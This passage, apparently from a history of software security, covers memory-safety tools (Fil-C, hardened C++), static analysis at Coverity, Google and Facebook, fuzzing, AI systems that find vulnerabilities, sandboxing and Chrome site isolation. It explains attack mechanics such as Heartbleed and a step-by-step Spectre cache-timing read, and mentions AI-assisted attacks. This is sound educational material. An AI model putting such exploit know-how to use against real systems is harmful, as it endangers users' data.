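Production software got a narrower form of checking through the C++ standard library. Many C++ programs keep their arrays in library containers that store their own length. A hardened version of the library compares each index with that length, which takes very little time and requires no annotations. Google reported in November 2024 that hardening had slowed its services by an average of 0.3 percent and exposed more than 1,000 bugs. It expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. The checks do not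 protect code that uses raw pointers, and they miss most temporal errors.

Apple returned to annotations for C. With its extension to Clang, the programmer of `greet` would mark `input` as "counted by" `length`. Inside a function, the compiler automatically uses fat pointers for local variables, which is safe because other libraries don't access those variables. Programmers therefore need annotations mainly where functions and libraries exchange pointers. Apple had already applied the extension to millions of lines of production code before proposing it to Clang's developers in 2023.

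Apple's experience shows that annotation can be practical in some cases, although Szekeres and colleagues had reported ten years earlier that most industry experts considered it impractical. Like IBM with the System/38, Apple controlled the compiler, the operating system and much of the software, so it could have its own programmers add the annotations. No comparable body of code used Checked C.

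### Fil-C

Filip Pizlo, who had worked on the software that runs Java and JavaScript programs, began a much more ambitious project, Fil-C, in 2023. It is a modified version of Clang that adds full memory-safety checks to ordinary C and C++, usually with few or no changes to the source. *InvisiCaps*, the project's own description of its pointers, presents them as a practical, thread-safe variant of SoftBound.

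Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, explains how it works:

1. Fil-C places two hidden words in front of each object on the heap. One contains the object's upper bound, and the other can point to a hidden second block of memory.
2. When the program stores a pointer in the object, its address goes where C code expects it. Its capability, which determines what memory it may access, goes in the hidden block.
3. When the program loads and uses the pointer, Fil-C checks the address against the capability. An attacker may be able to change the address, but the program has no way to reach the capability.
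4. When the program frees the object, Fil-C marks it as freed, and any later access stops the program. A garbage collector, which searches for memory no longer in use, waits until no pointers to the object remain before making its space available again.

Objects that contain pointers take up twice as much memory. Pizlo also solved SoftBound's problem with stale bounds by requiring everything a program loads to be compiled with Fil-C. This is feasible on Linux, where the source of most software is available, and Pizlo has compiled nearly all the programs and libraries of a basic Linux system this way. The kernel and part of Fil-C itself still need an ordinary compiler. The same approach would be much harder on Windows, where applications often contain files from several companies.

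According to Fil-C's documentation, programs run about four times slower in bad cases. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein ran nearly 9,000 small benchmarks of cryptographic software, which typically took one to four times as many processor cycles as with Clang. But one user found that QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, was about 30 times slower. *Fil-C 0.682* (2026) reports that Pizlo later added an analysis that made QuickJS more than six times faster and most other programs over 10 percent faster. Alden used a Fil-C version of the Bash command shell and noticed no difference, but Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs.

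Fil-C's home page lists CPython, OpenSSH and Emacs among the software that works with it. There is less evidence that people rely on these versions. In October 2025, Alden found one active contributor to Fil-C. In *New Proposal by Andrew*, a discussion on a Zig programming language forum, a participant asked about meaningful adoption, and nobody could name a popular example. Fil-C is therefore a prototype, though a usable and unusually complete one.

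The discussion was about a mid-2026 proposal by Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, to add an optional mode, inspired by Fil-C, that would check a Zig program and all the C and C++ code it depends on at run time. Kelley estimated a slowdown of one to six times, depending on the program. Some participants wanted the mode for network services or for tracking down bugs. Others doubted it was worth the effort for new code, or pointed out that AddressSanitizer already gives testers more detailed information. Zig 0.17 came out in October, according to Linuxiac's *Zig 0.17 Programming Language Lands With Reworked Build System* (2026), and Zig's *0.17.0 Release Notes* list no such mode.

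### The dispute with Rust's supporters

Kelley proposed a mode that would be "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)". The Rust compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs, but the language lets programmers bypass some of its rules in blocks marked `unsafe`. Pizlo has called Rust memory-unsafe because of these blocks, which Fil-C does not have.

Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, objects that this ignores the drawbacks of Fil-C. Many programs could run several times slower without anyone minding, but for others the slowdown, the garbage collector or the need to recompile every library is unacceptable, and Rust is often a good choice for those. Sarnacki also notes that Fil-C turns a vulnerability into a crash, which someone still has to fix and which an attacker may be able to exploit. Exceptions to Rust's rules seem to have done little damage so far. According to Google's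 figures for Android, which Sarnacki quotes, Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code.

Pizlo and Kelley have a point about what Rust guarantees. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find several memory-safety bugs in the library. Some of them affected programs written entirely in safe Rust, because the library's code contains `unsafe` blocks.

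But Fil-C also depends on a core of ordinary, unchecked code. Participants in the forum discussion pointed out that it does not reliably catch an overflow from one part of an object into another, so an attacker who overflows a name might still be able to change an administrator flag stored in the same structure. Rust's bounds checks would normally stop that attack. Neither Fil-C nor Rust gives complete protection, and for most projects the choice depends more on whether they already have a lot of C code and how much speed they can give up.

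*I want extern "fil-c"* (Kožar, 2026) proposes letting Rust programs call C libraries compiled with Fil-C. Old C code would become safe but slower, giving developers a reason to rewrite the busiest parts in Rust. Volunteers have adapted more than 100 software packages to build with Fil-C, which would help with testing. The interface does not exist yet, and it would have to pass pointers between two systems that represent them differently, the same problem that made code using fat pointers incompatible with ordinary C libraries.

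## 1990 to 2026: static analysis and fuzzing

Fil-C and Checked C change the program that customers run. Static analysis, which predicts faults from the code alone, and fuzzing, which searches for inputs that crash the program, help developers find bugs before release without changing the program. Neither method slows down the released program, yet many developers ignored the findings of both for years, so overhead cannot explain the neglect.

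### Checking the rules of a kernel

Systems software has to follow many rules that a C compiler doesn't check. For example, a kernel function that disables interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, normally has to re-enable them before it returns. In 2000 a Stanford University group led by Dawson Engler published *Checking System Rules Using System-Specific, Programmer-Written Compiler Extensions* (Engler, Chelf and colleagues), which described a small language in which programmers could write such rules for the compiler to check.

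The extension for interrupts has two states, enabled and disabled. It follows every path through a function, changes state at each call that switches interrupts on or off, and prints a warning if a path ends with them off. This is a simplified version of a function in a Linux disk driver:

```c
cli();                       /* interrupts off */
if (pool == NULL)
    return NULL;             /* they stay off */
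/* ... take a buffer from the pool ... */
restore_flags(flags);        /* interrupts back on */
return buffer;
```

The function works until the pool of buffers runs out. An ordinary test would miss the bug unless the pool happened to be empty at the time, whereas the extension checked both paths without running either. A fuller version of the extension found 82 errors in Linux.

The group's extensions found roughly 500 errors in four systems. Programmers who barely knew the systems wrote most of the extensions, and most extensions were less than 100 lines long. Papers on formal verification, which tries to prove that code meets a specification, typically reported two errors at most, because people had to write the specifications by hand and could do so only for small pieces of code.

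A year later the group found a way to look for some bugs without telling the analyzer which rules the code had to follow. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues) treated code as evidence of what its programmer believed. If a function reads through a pointer, the programmer must have believed the pointer was valid. If the next line checks whether it is null, the programmer must have believed it might not be valid. The analyzer can report the contradiction without knowing which belief is right.

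### What Coverity learned from its customers

According to the slides *System specific static bug finding*, the group had found more than 2,000 bugs in Linux by 2002, and companies were asking for the technology. The group's members founded Coverity to sell it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the company's account of what happened next, admits they had expected to need little more than "a pretty box".

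Even getting hold of the code was difficult. At first, Coverity recorded the commands that built a customer's program and reran them with its own tool in place of the compiler. On one customer's machine, the tool misread a directory name, so a cleanup command deleted every file and the customer had to reinstall Linux.

Compilers also accept much code that the C standard forbids. Customers assumed that any code their compiler accepted was correct, so they blamed Coverity's tool when it rejected such code. The company had a team of some of its best engineers working full-time on this problem alone, and it bought obsolete compilers on eBay to find out what code they accepted.

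Customers did not always care about the bugs either. Some shrugged when shown an obvious memory error in important code, and said the program would crash and someone would call. Others denied there was a bug. One programmer insisted that C allowed a write one position past the end of an array, but C only allows a pointer to that position.

False positives did the most damage to adoption. When more than about 30 percent of a tool's reports were false, people began to ignore it. They also dismissed true reports they found confusing, which lowered their trust further and made them quicker to dismiss the next one. The first few reports mattered most, and three false ones in a row could lose a customer. Coverity aimed for a false positive rate below 20 percent in its established checks, and usually accepted missing some bugs to achieve that.

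Coverity left out some analyses that worked because it could not explain the results to many of its users. For many years, its product did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, although the company could find them without much difficulty. A customer who didn't understand a report would label it false, and would then trust reports about simpler bugs less. The company reserved its most sophisticated analysis for suppressing false reports, because users didn't need to understand how that worked.

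Even improvements to Coverity's tool could upset customers. At one company, the tool had found about 2,400 errors, and programmers had fixed about half. A new version then found 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5 percent per release and avoided randomized methods entirely, since their results might differ between runs.

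Despite this, the business grew. In *A couple billion lines of code later*, Chou, Chelf and colleagues counted more than 400 customers in 2008. The number reached about 700 by the end of 2009. From 2006 to 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security also sponsored free scans of open-source software. According to Maxwell, who presented the program's results, it started with 35 projects, grew to more than 300 and led to over 15,000 fixes.

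Coverity's percentages are rules of thumb from one company's sales, not experimental results, but interviews with developers support the same conclusion. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 people, 16 of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but 19 complained that warnings did not explain the problem well enough, 17 had trouble adapting the tools to their needs, and 14 disliked how the tools presented their results. Some said they could tolerate many false positives if the warnings were easier to sort through.

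Nineteen interviewees also stressed that a tool had to fit the way they already worked. "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it," one of them said. Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used such tools, so their study does not measure how many developers had never heard of the tools.

### The same warning at a better moment

Google had already learned this from experience. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) recounts three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, an academic tool that looks for suspicious patterns in Java programs. In 2006 the company ran it every night and listed the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted through the warnings and filed bug reports, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They judged 1,746 worth a bug report but fixed only 640,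 or 16 percent of those reviewed. A third version posted warnings during code review, when colleagues check a change before it becomes part of the product. Developers still considered too many of the warnings useless, and Google dropped this version in 2011.

The approach that lasted had stricter rules. Google turned the most reliable checks into compiler errors, after automatically fixing every existing violation in its code so that it would still compile. It showed less certain warnings during code review, and only if developers found at least 90 percent of them worth acting on. Google counted any warning the developer didn't act on as a false positive, even if the bug was real. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" on more than 5,000 warnings a day, while about 250 a day were marked "Not useful".

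Google also surveyed developers who had encountered the same problems at different stages. They considered 74 percent of the issues real when the compiler reported them, but only 21 percent when the fix was for code already checked in. Google's explanation was that testing and code review had probably caught the more serious errors by then. Facebook compared how many warnings its programmers fixed, rather than asking for their opinions. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, an analyzer that grew out of academic research on proving programs correct. At first Infer ran every night on all of the company's Android code, and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the programmers who seemed best placed to resolve them, but almost nobody fixed any. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review.

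| Tool | How developers got the warnings | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs at Google, 2009 | Company-wide week of reviewing a backlog | Fixed 16% of the warnings they reviewed |
| Infer at Facebook | Individual issues from a nightly run | Fixed almost none |
| Infer at Facebook | Comments during code review | Fixed more than 70% |

Infer ran the same analysis for nightly reports and code review, with the same rate of false positives, which the team believed to be under 20 percent. Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. A nightly report interrupted other work, and it often concerned code that they had not written or no longer worked on. During code review they were already thinking about the change, and their own change had usually caused the problem. An earlier post by Facebook put the fix rate even higher, at around 80 percent.

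The comparison is imperfect because the nightly sample was tiny and included old bugs in code that had been running for years, while the comments covered only new ones. Programmers have some reason to leave old code alone, since any change to working code may break it. Coverity's customers often recorded their existing bugs and fixed only new ones for the same reason. Still, a jump from nearly zero to 70 percent is too large to be an accident, and much of the benefit probably comes from showing programmers only the bugs they have just introduced.

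Facebook also succeeded in detecting concurrency errors, which Coverity had given up on. Its engineers were about to split part of the Android app into tasks that run at the same time, and they asked the Infer team for help. The team had planned to work for another year on a tool that could prove such errors absent. Instead, it released a simpler tool that might miss errors but gave few false alarms. Unlike Coverity's users, these engineers already knew they had a problem and wanted to understand the results.

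### Random characters

Fuzzing began in 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. The storm added random characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that they crashed ordinary Unix programs. He offered the problem to his students as a class project. Three teams tried it and one succeeded, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter written for a course at the university.

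*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters. The three researchers fed these to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail readers, on several versions of Unix. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding. Since checking for this didn't require knowing the correct output, a script could run all the tests and save the input that caused each crash.

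Between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the programs failed, depending on the system. The team traced the failures to their causes where it could. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that the Morris worm had exploited in fingerd.

The first journal to receive the paper rejected it, and one reviewer suggested that Miller leave the field. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* attributes the rejection to the paper's lack of formal prose and equations. Regehr, a computer scientist who works on random testing, similarly attributes the method's low standing to reviewers who dislike simple solutions and want proofs and guarantees, which random testing cannot offer. Reviewers for the magazine *Communications of the ACM* were more sympathetic, and it published the paper in December 1990. System administrators were quicker to see the paper's value. Within days, *Reliability of Unix utilities*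 (Hayman, 1990), a post by the manager of a university's workstations, recommended it to all Unix programmers.

But few software companies acted on it. The Wisconsin group gave away its tools, its random inputs and its list of bugs, and then repeated the tests. These are the shares of programs that failed:

| System | 1990 study | 1995 study | 2020 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 29% | 23% | |
| Hewlett-Packard | 33% | 18% | |
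| IBM | 24% | 20% | |
| GNU utilities | | 6% | |
| Linux | | 9% | 12% |
| macOS | | | 16% |
| FreeBSD | | | 19% |

Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found in *Fuzz Revisited* that many of the bugs they had reported five years earlier remained. Free software did much better than commercial software. They suggested that a user of the GNU utilities could report a bug to a named person who cared about it, while a large company might take a year to release a fix. The latest tests, reported in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), used a different set of programs and larger inputs, so the apparent decline in Linux's reliability may not be real. But they show that simple fuzzing could still crash well-known software three decades later, including the debugger gdb on all three systems.

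### Fuzzing guided by coverage

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program reads image files and rejects any that do not begin with four particular bytes. A random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, so nearly all the tests exercise only the code that rejects bad files. The Wisconsin group had noticed the problem in 1995, when it found more bugs in graphical programs by sending them random but valid mouse and keyboard events. But someone first had to describe the valid events, and would have to do the same for every other kind of input.

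American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, avoided most of this work by watching which parts of the program each input reached. Michał Zalewski, a security engineer at Google, released it in 2013. A special compiler adds a little code at each branch of the program to record which way it went, and AFL then repeats a simple cycle:

1. It takes a file from a queue, which at first contains a few examples supplied by the user.
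2. It trims the file as far as it can without changing the path the program takes.
3. It makes many altered copies, for instance by flipping bits, replacing numbers with extreme values or joining pieces of two files.
4. It runs the program on each copy and saves any that cause a crash or a hang.
5. If a copy made the program take a branch that no earlier input had taken, or take one a markedly different number of times, AFL adds that copy to the queue.

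The fifth step makes the image format manageable. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so AFL keeps the file and builds on it. A fuzzer that altered only the next byte would need 256 tries per byte on average, or about 1,000 in all instead of 4.3 billion. AFL takes longer because it alters other bytes too. The fifth step doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes in one instruction, because a file with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as a file with none.

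Researchers had more sophisticated methods, such as treating the path to a branch as a set of equations and solving them for an input that reaches it. American Fuzzy Lop's documentation calls these methods promising in experiments but too slow and unreliable in practice. Its *Technical Details* describes the tool as "a collection of hacks" whose only real principles are speed, reliability and ease of use. Academics adopted the tool as widely as industry did. Nine years after its release, Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues noted in *Registered Report* that many of its design choices remained untested because people usually copied it unchanged and built on top of it.

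### Heartbleed and OSS-Fuzz

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A client could test whether a connection was alive by sending a short message along with its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so a client could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive almost 64 KB of adjacent server memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key. The bug had been in released versions for two years.

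Static analysis and fuzzing had both missed Heartbleed. Coverity's Andy Chou acknowledged that its analyzer had not detected the bug and described a new heuristic that would. The difficulty was recognizing that an attacker controlled the length of the read. Miller and colleagues say that even the best static analyzers have had little success with errors of this kind. A simple fuzzer would probably have missed the bug too, because reading past the end of a buffer often causes no crash. AddressSanitizer solves this problem by stopping the program at the first bad read. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined it with the fuzzer AFL and found Heartbleed in about six hours. Böck knew there was a bug to find, which made the test easier, but his result suggests that the tools to catch Heartbleed existed and nobody had used them on OpenSSL.

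The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund that the PaX Team later approached. With the fund's help, Google developed OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) explained that the service was needed because buffer overflows and use of freed memory have serious consequences. A project must supply build instructions and a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the project's code. Google provides the computers, filters out duplicate crashes, reports each bug privately with the input that triggers it, and later reruns that input to check whether the bug is fixed.

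When OSS-Fuzz launched, it was running about 4 trillion tests a week and had found 150 bugs, according to LWN's *Google's OSS-Fuzz project* (2016). Five months later, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the service often caught new bugs within hours of the change that introduced them. Google also began paying projects to join at that time. By January 2021 the service had found more than 25,000 bugs in 375 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* documentation. By May 2025 Google counted more than 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, in addition to 13,000 vulnerabilities.

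Google also built syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels started by Dmitry Vyukov. Programs ask a kernel for services through system calls, and many kernel bugs appear only after several calls in a particular order. Syzkaller therefore generates short programs made of system calls, using descriptions of the arguments each call expects. It runs them in virtual machines, because a test that triggers a bug can crash the whole system, and keeps the programs that reach new kernel code. Since 2017 a companion service, syzbot, has continuously tested the latest versions of Linux and emailed the bugs it finds to the developers, who had fixed more than 5,000 of them by 2025.

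### Why a crash is hard to dismiss

A static analyzer's report is a prediction that the developer has to check by following the reasoning, sometimes through dozens of steps and several files. The developer may reasonably doubt whether the program can ever reach the predicted state. A fuzzer's report includes an input that crashes the program, so the developer can run it to see the failure and again to check the fix. Developers therefore cannot mistake a true report for a false positive just because they don't understand it, which was Coverity's main problem.

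The Wisconsin studies show that supplying bugs and the inputs that triggered them was not enough, because companies received both in 1990 and left many of the bugs unfixed. By 2016 memory errors had become a recognized security threat, coverage had made fuzzing far more effective, and AddressSanitizer could identify the line at fault. Google was also paying for the machines and for sorting the results. Volunteers who maintained a library had to write one short function and then got a steady supply of confirmed bugs for free.

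Static analysis can examine code that no test reaches and find violations that cause no crash. At Facebook, another analyzer, Zoncolan, found 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers did. Its reports about existing code went to security specialists, who tolerated more false alarms than other programmers did. Large software companies now routinely use both static analysis and fuzzing, but a small open-source project could benefit from fuzzing without employing anyone to judge warnings.

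### AI systems that find and confirm bugs

Language models made it possible to combine static analysis and fuzzing. A model can flag a possible bug in code, as a static analyzer does, then generate an input and run the program on it to check whether the bug is real.

The US defense research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalists built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted the flaws, and a team scored for finding one only if it supplied an input that triggered it. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not known about. Each task cost about $152 on average. Most of the teams combined language models with conventional fuzzers, so the results do not show what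 the models could have done alone.

Google's Big Sleep project had given a more direct comparison in November 2024, when its AI agent found an exploitable memory error in a development version of the database SQLite. OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because its SQLite tests did not cover the part of the program that contained it. Even after the team adjusted a fuzzer to cover this part, 150 processor-hours of fuzzing failed to find the bug.

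By 2026 such discoveries were common. The Anthropic model that exploited the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw worked much as a human researcher does. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program's source code and a machine to run it on. The model formed a hypothesis, tested it and, if the hypothesis was right, wrote a report with a working demonstration. They also tried it on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, many of which Google had been fuzzing for years. The model produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity grades and took complete control of ten programs.

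People now have trouble fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are found. Over 99 percent of those the model had found were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues published their results in April. Many had been found only weeks earlier, but a long list of bugs can stay unfixed. When Coverity's tool found more than a thousand at once, its customers set them aside and worked only on new ones. That is riskier when attackers can generate a similar list.

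### False reports and faster attacks

The same models also let people who know little about security produce reports that look convincing. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, estimated in July 2025 that about 20 percent of the security reports the project received were worthless AI output. Only about 5 percent of that year's reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

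By Coverity's standard, a source with 95 percent false positives is useless, and a commercial customer would have switched it off. A maintainer cannot safely do that, because one of the reports may be another Heartbleed, and checking each one takes hours of work that its sender did not do. Some of the bad reports were written without AI, and some reports that relied on it were excellent. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of problems that he had found mainly with AI-based analyzers and had examined before sending. The list led to about 50 fixes. A working demonstration partly substitutes for this kind of checking, because a maintainer can run it before studying the explanation.

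Attackers have the same tools and don't need a maintainer to agree with them. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated hacking tools with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency saw no new kinds of attack, but AI had made familiar ones faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

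## 1997 to 2026: privilege separation, browser sandboxes and site isolation

Programs that developers have analyzed and fuzzed for years still contain bugs that attackers find first. Privilege separation and sandboxing limit what an attacker can do after taking over part of a program. Both apply least privilege, the rule Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975 that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires.

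### qmail and its author's doubts

Sendmail, the most popular mail server of the mid-1990s, broke this rule by running entirely as root, so a small bug anywhere in its 41,000 lines could let an attacker take control of the machine. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later benchmarked Fil-C, got tired of Sendmail's security holes and wrote a replacement, qmail, releasing version 1.0 in February 1997.

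In *The qmail security guarantee*, Bernstein explains how qmail divides its work among small programs, only two of which run as root. The programs that receive mail, manage the queue and send mail use three separate accounts and do not trust one another. An intruder who took over all of these programs still could not take over the system. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later, more than a million mail servers ran qmail, and nobody had won the money.

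In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and wrote that it had not helped qmail at all. He attributed the program's security to its small size and very few bugs. An exploitable bug in the part that sends mail would have let an attacker read and alter all outgoing messages without becoming root, which is a disaster for a mail server.

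Bernstein wanted to confine code so tightly that its bugs could not compromise the user's security. Suppose a JPEG decoder can only read one file and write one bitmap. An attacker who takes it over with a malicious picture can make it output any image, but they could have done the same by sending that image instead.

qmail's own security record is now less clean. In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported flaws that Bernstein dismissed on the grounds that exploiting them would take gigabytes of memory, more than anyone gave a qmail process. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020) reports that the security firm Qualys found a way to exploit one of them remotely. According to Qualys, Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, presumably because they set no memory limit. But that makes qmail's safety depend on how each system is configured.

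### OpenSSH

Bernstein's criticism applies less well to programs that need root for only a few operations. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, needs root to use the server's private key and to create terminals. It used to keep root privileges for the whole session, even while processing whatever arrived from the network. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split OpenSSH in two, as they describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

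When someone connects, a small root process called the monitor starts a second process, which gives up its privileges. The second process runs under an otherwise unused account, sees an empty directory in place of the file system, and handles all the network data. A login with a password then works as follows:

1. The unprivileged process negotiates encryption with the client. To prove the server's identity, it sends the monitor a cryptographic summary of the negotiation. The monitor signs this with the private key and returns only the signature.
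2. The unprivileged process sends the user's name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
3. It sends the password, and the monitor replies whether the password is correct.
4. If so, the unprivileged process hands over its working data and exits. The monitor starts a new process with the privileges of that user, which takes over the data and continues the session.

The monitor accepts only the requests that are valid at each stage, and shuts down on any other. An attacker who controls the unprivileged process therefore cannot read the key or skip the password check. When the user later needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes the open file to the user's process. Provos and colleagues point out that an open file is ordinarily the only kind of capability a Unix process has, so OpenSSH used a small part of what Dennis and Van Horn had proposed in 1966.

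Privilege separation required changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. Two thirds of the code, counting libraries, now ran without special privileges. From this, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker root, assuming bugs are spread evenly through the code.

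"Preventing Privilege Escalation" gives better evidence in its review of five known bugs that affected OpenSSH. Three let anyone on the network become root without logging in, and two let any logged-in user do so. Privilege separation would have contained all five, including some discovered after it was built. One was in a compression library from another project, so even a perfect audit of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it.

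OpenSSH's documentation first described privilege separation as on by default and later as mandatory. Few other defenses have become mandatory. But splitting a program takes work from someone who understands it, and other projects were slow to do it. Kilpatrick (2003) offered a general library for this in *Privman* and complained that existing approaches to secure programming on Unix were not gaining acceptance.

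### Chrome's sandbox

Browsers were an obvious candidate because they process complicated files from untrusted sources. Yet in 2008 Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single unit, so a bug in an image decoder could expose all of a user's files. Google released Chrome that September. Its developers assumed that some bugs would remain. The Chromium Blog post *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes perfect code as "almost impossible" in a project of that size.

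Barth, Jackson and Reis compare Chromium's design to OpenSSH's in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. The rendering engine, about a million lines of code, interprets web pages, runs their scripts and decodes their images. It runs in sandboxed processes, roughly one per tab, that cannot open the user's files. A privileged part called the browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen on the engine's behalf. To upload a photo, for example, the user picks it in a window that the browser kernel displays, and this choice lets the rendering engine upload that one file.

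To test the division, Barth and colleagues took every vulnerability that the makers of the three older browsers had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out where it would have been in Chrome:

| Location in Chrome's design | All vulnerabilities | Those that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
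| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious bugs, or 70 percent. Moving more code into it would not have helped much, because 8 of the 11 bugs in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of a browser has to communicate with the operating system. These bugs are from other browsers, and the companies counted them differently, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

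Chrome's design also limited the damage from a real bug found before release. The team discovered that the browser's XML parser would fetch any address named in a document, including files on the user's disk. When they tried to exploit this, the browser kernel blocked access to the files but fetched pages from other websites, as the design allowed. An attacker who controlled the rendering engine could still read the user's cookies for every site and act as that user on any of them.

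### One process per site

This gap grew more serious as people moved their mail, files and banking to the web. Several research browsers had already put each website in its own process, but none could display the whole web. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains how Google did both in Chrome.

The hardest part was frames, which let one page display another inside it. Suppose a news page contains a frame from a bank. Chrome used to render both in one process, where a bug would let the news site read the bank's page. With site isolation, a separate process draws each site's part, and the browser's privileged process combines the results and passes along the few messages that the web's rules allow. Every feature that dealt with a whole page had to change. To search a page for a word, for example, Chrome now has each process search its own part, and it must not reveal to the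 news site whether the word appears in the bank's frame.

Separate processes were not enough, because a page can request almost any file on the web. A malicious page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the data would be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files, the formats that usually carry private data. Web servers often mislabel scripts as HTML, so relying on labels alone would have blocked 20 percent of responses. Chrome also checks how each file begins, which reduces the figure to less than 1 percent but lets some private files through.

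The designers made a similar compromise over what counts as a site. The web's security rules normally keep mail.google.com and pay.google.com apart, but Chrome treats them as one site because up to 13.4 percent of page loads use an old feature that lets pages on related subdomains access each other.

The work took five years, and about 350 people added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. Google first used the new design in 2017 to separate web pages from browser extensions, which affected only about 1 percent of page loads. That December it let companies isolate websites of their choice.

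### Spectre

A month later, in January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that read memory without exploiting any bug in the software. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a check and runs ahead before it knows the answer. Consider a script that contains this harmless-looking code:

```js
if (i < table.length)
    x = probe[table[i] * 4096];
```

1. The attacker's script runs the code many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
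2. The script then sets `i` far beyond the end of the table. While the processor waits for the table's length, it runs ahead and reads a byte that belongs to something else, perhaps a password. If the byte is 83, the processor also reads element 83 × 4096 of `probe`.
3. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but that element of `probe` stays in its cache.
4. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible elements. The fast one reveals that the byte was 83.

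The bounds check is correct, and the program never officially reads outside the table. JavaScript's memory safety was no longer enough to keep one site's data from another in the same process. (Meltdown, a related attack disclosed at the same time, needed a separate fix in operating systems.)

Browser makers first responded to Spectre by making their clocks less precise, but attackers could build other clocks or amplify the timing differences. They also changed their JavaScript compilers to block risky speculative execution, which slowed some programs by up to 15 percent and still missed some variants. Site isolation didn't prevent the attack, but it kept other sites' data out of the attacker's process. In July, Reis (2018) announced in *Mitigating Spectre With Site Isolation in Chrome* that Chrome 67 had turned it on for desktop users. Google could then undo the other two measures.

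Spectre did not prompt the project, which was years old and nearly finished. It did change how much overhead Google would tolerate. According to Reis and colleagues, the Chrome team accepted the extra memory because the attacks were so severe and the alternatives so poor. They measured the overhead by comparing two equal groups of Windows users over two weeks in October 2018:

| Measurement | Without site isolation | With site isolation | Increase |
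|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | 51% |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 9% |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2% |
| The same after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28% |

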